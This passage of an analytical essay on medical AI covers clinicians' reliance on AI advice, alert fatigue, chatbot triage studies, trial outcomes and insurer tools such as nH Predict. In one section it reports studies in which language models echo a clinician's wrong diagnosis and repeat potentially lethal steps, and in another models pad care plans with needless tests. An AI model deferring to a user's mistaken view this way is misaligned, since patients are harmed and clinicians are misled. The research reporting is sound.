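Variation in advice has little value in itself, since a model that always recommends A does better than doctors who vary without asking patients what they want. But the model's errors always fall on the same people. A patient who wants B has a 40 per cent chance of hearing it recommended by one of the doctors, and a better chance if she sees a second. The model gives the 40 patients who want B the wrong advice however often they ask. If people who want B mostly share a religion or a disability, the model consistently gives that group the wrong advice.

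A single model is at least easier to examine and correct than thousands of doctors, and a developer can change its advice everywhere at once, even unintentionally. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, autonomy's share had doubled from 6 per cent in GPT-5.2 to 12 per cent, justice's share had fallen by more than half, and the usual recommendation had changed in 6 of the 50 cases. The new profile fell just within the physicians' range. A patient who asked about one of those six dilemmas before and after the update would have received opposite advice, with no indication that the model's priorities had changed.

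## How clinicians use the advice and whether patients do better

Healthcare software usually gives its advice to a clinician, who decides what to do with it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold until a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the prompt, but the software could not listen to his heart itself.

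A system with an excellent objective does not help a patient if the clinician ignores its advice. The patient also loses the benefit of a clinician's good judgement if she abandons it because it differs from the software's advice. Testing the software alone does not reveal either problem, so some researchers now test clinicians and software together.

### Following good and bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6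 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When a doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the citations made a large difference.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

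Trusting the citations was mostly sensible. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. The danger is a wrong answer with a source that appears to support it. Doctors dropped a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases. The sample is small, and the citations may not have been the cause, because doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

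The counts also imply that CORA was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying all its answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar result from a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Doctors scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Both studies used questions with agreed answers, so they don't support removing the doctor from decisions that depend on what a patient wants. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that a doctor's review will catch the software's mistakes and keep its benefits.

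Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening. In another experiment, doctors given the same wrong advice did about as badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

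Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for example by rechecking a spot it has marked on a scan. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much work as making one. This is plausible, though the radiologists had the images in front of them and still followed bad suggestions. One difference is that each suggestion was a conclusion, a category of cancer risk, rather than a place to look.

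### When the doctor steers the model

Doctors also influence the advice AI gives them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. The researchers then gave it the case again with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis.

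The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when an expert's opinion included it, and 5.4 points less often when the opinion left it out. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while the Gemini 3 Pro versions barely changed.

The misleading opinions also contained next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, and independent clinicians rated how much harm each could do. The models repeated an average of 32.1 per cent of the steps that could have killed the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of them, compared with 11.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average to 5.3 per cent. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

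Together with the CORA results, this suggests how a model could reinforce a doctor's mistake. A doctor types in her own wrong diagnosis and asks for a second opinion. The model includes her diagnosis in its list, perhaps with a citation, and she becomes more confident because the model seems to agree with her. Neither study tested this whole sequence.

The same thing could happen with a patient's wishes. Suppose Ruth's doctor describes her as "non-compliant" and asks how to educate her about her water tablets. The model may write a leaflet, when it would otherwise have asked why she stopped taking them.

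As an obvious precaution, the doctor could ask for the model's view before giving her own. This would lose some of the 20-point gain from giving the model expert opinions, but probably little that matters to her, because the experts' lists already contained the correct diagnosis and part of the gain came from the model repeating it.

### Too many alerts

Clinicians can only follow advice that they have time to read. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of software that wasted their attention. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Staff would have to look into about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

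A model may be worth using even when few of its alerts are correct. Under the threshold formula, responding to a typical alert is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a case of sepsis is more than about seven times the harm of a needless check. But the formula assumes that every needless check does the same harm. A nurse who has already responded to many false alarms during a shift may barely glance at the next patient and miss a case of sepsis.

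Other hospitals found similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 patients and found that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

The second version does considerably better on this measure, at 82 to 92 per cent in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays. But the study also found a large number of alerts, most of them false. This can happen with any uncommon condition. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It sends 114 alerts, of which 98 are false.

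Penda Health, which runs the clinic where Njeri works, had to deal with this when it introduced AI Consult, the software behind her yellow box. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician types and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to acknowledge a red one before they continue. In early tests, the software sent red alerts whenever details of the patient's history were missing, so Penda made it more lenient.

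Penda then tracked the share of visits that ended with a red problem unresolved. At first it was 35 to 40 per cent, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Managers made the software faster, coached the staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The rate stayed at about 40 per cent among clinicians without the alerts but fell to 20 per cent among those with them, mostly because of how people used the software.

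### The clinician as the patient's guardian

The usual safeguard against a bad objective is to give a clinician the final word, as the World Medical Association recommends. This makes sense because doctors can ask Ruth why she stopped her tablets, notice that Nadia's knees are cold and mottled, and refuse to follow a recommendation that makes no sense. Doctors also have a professional duty to the patient and usually some legal responsibility for what happens.

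The argument assumes that doctors know what their patients want and act on it. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to doubt this. It examines why Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, spends so much more per patient in some regions than in others. According to *Regional Variation in Health Care* (NBER, 2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study, regional averages range from less than $7,000 to nearly $14,000 per patient, and differences in illness and income do not explain the gap.

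Cutler and colleagues asked patients what care they would want in hypothetical situations and doctors how they would treat hypothetical patients, then compared the answers with Medicare spending. Doctors' beliefs about treatment explained the most variation in spending, while patients' wishes explained little. The researchers estimate that 35 per cent of spending on end-of-life care and 12 per cent of spending on heart attack patients is associated with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support.

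Economists disagree about how much patients' demand and doctors' supply each contribute to regional differences in health care spending. *Drivers of Variation in Health Care Spending Across US Counties* cites work that attributes the differences to both. Spending is an imperfect measure of whether patients got the care they wanted.

In the early 1980s, men in some parts of the United States were much more likely than men elsewhere to have an operation for an enlarged prostate. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* explains that the difference came from local urologists' theories about the benefits of surgery, and that patients usually followed their advice. Later research found that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual problems much more often than doctors had realised. On average, patients wanted surgery less often than urologists were performing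 it, though some would still have chosen it.

A model trained on those urologists' decisions would have recommended too many operations, and the urologists would have approved them. Clinicians are good at catching mistakes that look strange to them, but not mistakes that their profession shares.

Payment also affects how long a doctor can spend finding out what a patient wants. Some developers hope that AI will take over paperwork and leave more time for conversation. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) reports on a panel where the cardiologist Haider Warraich asked what incentive a health system would have to let doctors spend the saved time this way. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health was more hopeful, but she agreed that how insurers pay for care was the problem and expected some patients to pay extra for a doctor's time.

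The case for letting a doctor overrule the software depends on her reason. If Ruth has said she would rather sleep, or the doctor has seen something that isn't in the record, the doctor has information the software lacks. If the doctor merely thinks a different diagnosis is more likely, the results with CORA and GPT-4 suggest that she should at least get another opinion before rejecting the advice.

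Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with a system, though nobody has yet shown that this improves safety. The rate alone would be hard to interpret, because doctors who always accept the system's advice may have excellent software or may have stopped reading the advice. Hospitals could also ask doctors to record what kind of reason they had for disagreeing.

Setting clinicians a target for accepting advice could work against patients. Penda ranked its clinicians by how rarely they left a red alert unresolved. If a patient refuses a recommended test and the alert stays red, the clinician who respected that refusal moves down the ranking.

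### Fewer errors, but no clear change in recovery

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, read the notes from a sample of the visits and looked for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

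Penda also phoned patients eight days later to ask how they were. Among those treated with the software's help, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those treated without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data.

The published figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without AI Consult. Yet more than 95 per cent of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Many illnesses in primary care get better without the right treatment, and the reviewers also counted failings such as a missing follow-up plan as errors. Some of the improvement with AI Consult may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the software prompted clinicians to record more and the reviewers saw only the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the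 study and took part in the analysis.

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure among patients within 14 days. This included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and dying, as well as problems that doctors had to judge, such as an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis.

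| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median satisfaction score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the software. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with it, but the result was compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in failures, although the raw rate did not fall. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of those in the other group.

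Expert reviewers again preferred the notes that clinicians wrote with AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high as without it. The software cost 4 cents per patient, and the reviewers found no serious harm from it.

The experts rated about 92 per cent of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5 per cent of them and ignored 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinicians' actions were justified in just 28.4 per cent of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the advice. Misleading notes affected GPT-4o more than any other model in Lopez and colleagues' tests, although those tests involved spotting errors rather than giving a second opinion.

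AI Consult may still help patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent, which was optimistic for software that only comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Two weeks is also too short to see some of the most important benefits. If Njeri had sent the baby home with a diagnosis of a cold and the cold had cleared up, the trial might well have counted his treatment as a success.

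### When there is no clinician

Many people ask a chatbot instead of a clinician. In a March 2026 poll cited by Health Data Management, 32 per cent of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Warraich told the panel about two patients whom ChatGPT had prompted to seek help, one of whom turned out to have had a heart attack. A cardiologist is less likely, though, to hear from people who stayed at home because a chatbot reassured them.

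*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read a description of someone with symptoms, then said what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and their own knowledge.

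When the models had the full description and worked without a human user, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. They had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only about a third of which were correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received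 advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the answer more seriously. All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask more questions. But neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real users would do, so a developer would have to test the newer model with people to find out. The study also measured whether people chose correctly, not whether they got better.

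### What trials measure

Khan and colleagues argue that trials of medical AI seldom use patient-important outcomes, meaning results that patients care about, such as pain, loss of sight or the ability to work. They don't give a count for AI trials, but they cite a finding that only 18 per cent of randomised diabetes trials had such a result as their main outcome. The rest used substitutes that are quicker to measure. The review of 627 AI trials described earlier is consistent with their argument, since 76 per cent of those trials included no measure reported by patients.

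The best trials of medical AI also leave it unclear whether patients do better. Sánchez describes one in which software raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, but the trial did not measure whether fewer people got cancer. In another, software got stroke patients into treatment about 11 minutes sooner, but the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better.

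MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 105,000 women, went further than most trials in measuring patient outcomes. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and spent 44 per cent less effort reading scans. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. This suggests that the lighter workload did not cause more missed cancers. But MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which can harm women by leading to surgery they did not need.

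Substitutes are reasonable when earlier research has established that improving them helps patients. They also make trials affordable. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1.5 per cent, a trial needs about 11,000 people in each group. If the outcome is ten times as common and falls from 20 to 15 per cent, about 920 are enough. Both numbers rise when researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. Trials of patient welfare are therefore much easier among people like Ruth, who often get worse, than among people with colds.

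Suppose Ruth's hospital wanted to test software that advises nurses on patients with heart failure. It could give the software to a randomly chosen half of its nurses and ask both groups' patients at the start what mattered most to them. Ruth would probably say sleeping through the night and staying out of a nursing home. Researchers who didn't know which group she was in could phone her after three and six months to ask about her symptoms and quality of life, and whether she had got what she wanted.

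The researchers would need to count patients who died, because an average of survivors alone could improve when the sickest people die. But scoring every death as 0 would have the same fault as the sepsis scale that gave hospice a 0, so they should report separately whether each patient's care matched her wishes. They should also record the extra tests and appointments that the software led to, and whether nurses had less time for other patients.

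Researchers could not get this information from old records, which seldom include what a patient hoped for. They would also need to know what the nurse thought before she saw the advice, what the software recommended and what she then did. Otherwise, if Ruth was no better off, they could not tell whether the advice was bad or the nurse had ignored it.

The follow-up would be the most laborious part, but the Kenyan trial suggests it is possible. Penda's routine calls produced outcome data for fewer than 40 per cent of patients. In the trial, research assistants kept phoning patients until they got an answer, and only 90 of about 9,700 were lost to follow-up.

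## When the buyer's interests differ from the patient's

Even if such a trial found that the software helped people like Ruth, her hospital might not buy it, because hospitals paid per admission lose income when patients stay well. The buyer's finances can also affect the software's advice, as Wachter shows with two hypothetical patients.

The first is a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week. He has no fever, no nerve symptoms and no history of cancer or injury, but rest and painkillers have not helped. Almost every guideline advises against an MRI scan at this point, because it is expensive and far more likely to find something harmless than something that matters. Software might recommend the scan anyway if it is set up to protect the doctor and the hospital from a malpractice suit, or to raise the income of a hospital that earns a fee for each scan.

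The second patient is a 58-year-old woman with obesity, pre-diabetes and early sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops and starts during the night. Her doctor thinks a GLP-1 drug, a newer type of weight-loss medicine, could greatly improve her long-term health. Software set up to serve her insurer, or a health system that pays for her care, might steer the doctor away from prescribing it.

The scan is a bad choice for the man and for whoever pays for it. Withholding the drug could be defensible if the money went to patients who would benefit more, but the doctor would need to know that cost was the reason. In both cases the software could give a plausible medical reason instead of the real one, such as ruling out a rare tumour or trying diet and exercise first.

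### Settings, defaults and purchases

An institution can get advice that suits it without altering the model. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study published in *NEJM AI* that gave 20 general-purpose language models the notes from 200 real visits and asked for a care plan for each. At 2026 Medicare rates, the models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the doctors' own plans cost $97. Much of the difference came from tests. Doctors had ordered no tests in about two-thirds of cases, and the models added tests in 45 to 79 per cent of those cases, depending on the model.

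The models recommended too much care, even though nobody had told them to raise anyone's income. The researchers compare this pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A hospital that earns a fee for each test would therefore gain from leaving the models as they are. When the researchers told the models to be careful with money, or extremely unwilling to spend it, the plans became cheaper but still included too much care. An insurer could easily add the same instruction.

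Neither setting is clearly best for the patient. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the doctor had left out. An instruction to save money could remove those useful tests along with the useless ones. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the models, because they saw only the notes while the doctors had seen the patients.

How the software presents its advice can matter as much as the advice. Wachter uses OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for doctors, on his phone, outside his hospital's record system, so he has to order any test himself. Suppose doctors order a scan for 10 per cent of patients with simple back pain when they have to fill in the form, and for 30 per cent when the form is already filled in and they have to cancel it. Moving the tool into the record system and having it fill in the form would then produce 200 extra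 scans for every 1,000 patients, even if its recommendations stayed the same.

The largest effect may come from which products hospitals buy. Nick Reber, whose company sells employers tools that steer patients to better and cheaper doctors, argues in *A misread MRI led to my spine surgeries* (2026) that healthcare adopts AI mostly where it raises revenue. Software could warn a doctor that a scan is unlikely to help, but hospitals have little reason to buy it because they earn money from the scan and any surgery that follows. In his company's data, back-pain patients who had a scan first were more than twice as likely to end up having surgery. People in worse pain are more likely to have both, so this doesn't prove that scans cause surgery, and Reber has a business interest in the argument. But health systems do buy most healthcare AI, accounting for about $1 billion of the $1.4 billion spent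 in 2025, compared with about $50 million for insurers, according to a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported by CNA.

Money also influences which systems researchers develop and how they test them. Khan and colleagues say that private sponsors treat research as an investment, seldom ask whether anyone needs it, and favour projects that finish quickly, which encourages the use of substitute outcomes in trials. They also cite a 2009 estimate that 85 per cent of health research is wasted, but that figure covers research in general, so it doesn't show that industry money increases waste.

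### A forecast of when a patient should go home

The best-documented dispute about an insurer's software concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool applies to people in Medicare Advantage, private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own Medicare programme. The government pays these plans a set amount for each member, so a plan generally keeps more money when it pays for less care.

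Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* tells his story and describes the software at issue, which compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

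Suppose Ruth breaks her hip, and of 100 earlier patients like her, half left the nursing facility within 17 days and half stayed longer. An estimate of 17 days would be sensible, and her family could use it to plan for her return. But if her insurer stopped paying for such patients after 17 days, about half would lose coverage before they would otherwise have left, however accurate the forecast was. The records could also mislead the software, because they show when patients went home rather than when they were ready to. Some may have left because an insurer stopped paying.

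Lokken's estate and other families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in this way, in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies it. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that owns naviHealth, said the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

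A staff target could make this distinction meaningless. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the software projected. For Ruth, 1 per cent of 17 days is about four hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff would have almost no room for judgement. If they applied it to an average, an employee who let Ruth stay three days longer would have to send other patients home early to compensate. A doctor could still sign every decision, and the software would officially remain a guide.

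On this account, nH Predict's objective was to forecast accurately, and managers added the goal of saving money through how they used it. The tool may also have been designed to save money. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's development goals, its expected benefits and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers the savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. It had resisted disclosure by arguing that maximising profit is normal business and not evidence of bad faith.

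### What the appeals show

The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time, and that the company knew this. The 90 per cent figure leaves out everyone who did not appeal, so it is not the software's error rate, although many people now quote it as one.

Insurers make a related decision when they approve or refuse a request to enter a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, covers such requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of them. Patients and their care providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those.

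Patients appealed 18 per cent of refusals and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those, or about 17 per cent of all refusals. The overall error rate would be about 17 per cent if every refusal that wasn't appealed was correct, and 95 per cent if those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably between the two, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some reversals may also have followed new paperwork rather than a mistake. Even so, the inspector general concludes that insurers initially refused some patients care that they needed.

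The appeal rate of 18 per cent is far above the lawsuit's 0.2 per cent, but the two figures concern different decisions. The inspector general counted requests to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is about insurers ending stays that had already begun. A frail patient who has three days to find the money or leave may be less able to appeal than one who is still in hospital with staff to help. This could explain the difference, though neither source tests it.

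NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of those. Insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11 per cent. The insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. A companion report covered two more intensive kinds of facility, and Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives naviHealth's refusal rates for them. The last column below comes from the court order, in which the judge accepted UnitedHealth's evidence about where it uses the tool.

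| Type of facility | Requests naviHealth refused | Does naviHealth use nH Predict there? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 14% | Yes |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 68% | No |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 73% | No |

Refusal rates are by far the highest in the places where naviHealth does not use the software. Some difference is expected, because intensive facilities cost more and have stricter entry criteria, and a patient refused there may go to a nursing facility instead. Still, the table gives reason not to blame the algorithm for every refusal. If a court banned nH Predict, a company that wanted to refuse care could still do so through its staff and rules.

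Some evidence suggests that the software increased refusals. The court order cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software. Because UnitedHealth adopted both together, we can't tell from the increase which was responsible.

Training software on past decisions could make the problem permanent. Michelle Mello, a co-author of a Stanford study, says in Norman and Tahir's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that AI could replicate "a bad human system" because it would learn from that system's data. If an insurer trained a model to predict which requests were refused, the model would learn to repeat refusals that nobody appealed, including the wrong ones. The inspector general found that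 insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent from everyone else. A model trained on those decisions might learn to treat living in a nursing home as a reason to refuse. Mello's team also found benefits in using AI for coverage decisions.

### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case ruled that federal law blocked several of the families' claims, but not those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question is whether they did, which is narrower than whether patients got the care they needed. UnitedHealth would have kept that promise even if a doctor had personally and wrongly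 cut off Ruth's rehabilitation.

The families now want to represent everyone in the same position. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave them until 14 September to present any expert evidence for this. In August they were also opposing UnitedHealth's request to add a new defence. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the dispute concerns their claim that members overpaid for their insurance because of the company's conduct.

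Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. According to Owens and Bettelheim, the allegation is that a predictive tool imposed a standard recovery time on patients who needed longer. Humana has said that a human stays involved whenever it uses such tools, but that doesn't establish how free that person is to depart from the estimate.

Patients suing Cigna say that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors' review was a formality. In October 2026, the patients asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

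### Medicare's pilot

The government's own Medicare programme required fewer than 400,000 prior authorisation reviews in 2023, while private Medicare plans carried out nearly 50 million. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing wider use of prior authorisation in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, and CMS requires a human clinician to make any refusal.

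CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for how well they do on quality measures. The goal of saving money is therefore built into the contract, whatever the software's designers intended. Suppose a company's share is 10 per cent. Refusing a $20,000 implant earns it $2,000, and approving the implant earns it nothing. If the implant would not have helped, the company has earned its money by sparing the patient a pointless operation. But it earns the same $2,000 for refusing an implant that would have let a patient walk without pain, unless it loses the money through an appeal or the quality adjustment.

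Supporters of this kind of review can point to much useless care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* explains that insurers use prior authorisation to reduce unnecessary or low-value treatment as well as to limit costs. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *How the waste in healthcare drives the U.S. debt* (2026) cites research suggesting that as much as half of US health spending brings no added benefit. One of its authors led the largest study of spine surgery, which found only a modest average benefit for slipped discs. The article says the benefit is even smaller for most other common spine conditions.

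Stopping unnecessary care can protect patients as well as save money. An operation that doesn't help still carries the risks of surgery, and the man with back pain would be better off if somebody stopped his scan. Doctors paid for each procedure have a financial incentive not to do so. The men who had unnecessary prostate operations in the 1980s might have benefited from a reviewer who knew the evidence better than their urologists did.

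A reviewer who knows that a large share of care is useless still doesn't know which requests to refuse. The *Los Angeles Times* article itself puts many surgical decisions in a category where the right choice depends on what an informed patient wants. An operation with a modest average benefit may be well worth having for a man who can't sit through a day's work, but a reviewer who applies one rule to everybody will refuse him along with the patients who would have done as well without it.

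The first figures from the pilot are rough. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an estimate by federal and company officials that reviewers in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests on the doctor's first attempt. In Washington state, one contractor approved 47 per cent of the requests it had decided by 30 March, according to a report that HEALTH CARE un-covered summarises. The publisher of that report campaigns for CMS to end the pilot.

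These rates can't show whether the reviewers were right. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 requests in Texas are for useless treatment. Reviewers who approve 620 requests refuse 380. They might have refused all 300 useless treatments and wrongly refused 80 patients, or refused only 150 useless treatments and wrongly refused 230 patients. To find out which happened, CMS would need independent doctors to check a random sample of approvals and refusals, and someone to ask the patients how they were a few months later.

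The evidence of delay is easier to interpret, though most of it comes from doctors with an interest in the outcome. An executive of a group of Ohio urologists estimated that decisions took about two weeks, though they are supposed to take 72 hours under the pilot. The Seattle Times interviewed patients who had waited months for treatment, including one who waited more than two months for pain treatment that allowed him to walk comfortably. Doctors can refuse to take part, but then the same companies may review the claim after treatment and reject it, which could leave the patient with the bill.

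Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says that its technology only speeds up approvals and never refuses care. Even if that is true, patients with unusual cases could still wait longest if the software approves easy cases at once and sends the rest to a queue for human review. The delays may be ordinary incompetence, since the online system in Ohio reportedly did not work until recently. But a payer saves money when patients give up waiting, so it has less reason to fix a system that is too slow than one that approves too much.

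According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a study by KFF, a health policy research group, found that the savings came largely from one treatment whose manufacturers had inflated the price. If so, Medicare could save much of the money by paying less for that treatment, without making anybody wait.

### Coding for revenue

Hospitals also use AI for their own purposes, such as billing. When a patient goes home, staff translate the doctor's notes into billing codes, and insurers pay more for some codes than for others. AI tools now read the notes and suggest codes, or prompt the doctor to document a condition she has not mentioned.

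Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a chest infection. His insurer pays $9,000 for a case of pneumonia and $14,000 for a case of sepsis, and he is ill enough that a doctor could justify either diagnosis. The software suggests sepsis. He gets the same antibiotics and goes home on the same day as he would have with a pneumonia diagnosis, but the hospital earns $5,000 more. If his plan makes him pay 20 per cent of the bill, he pays $1,000 more.

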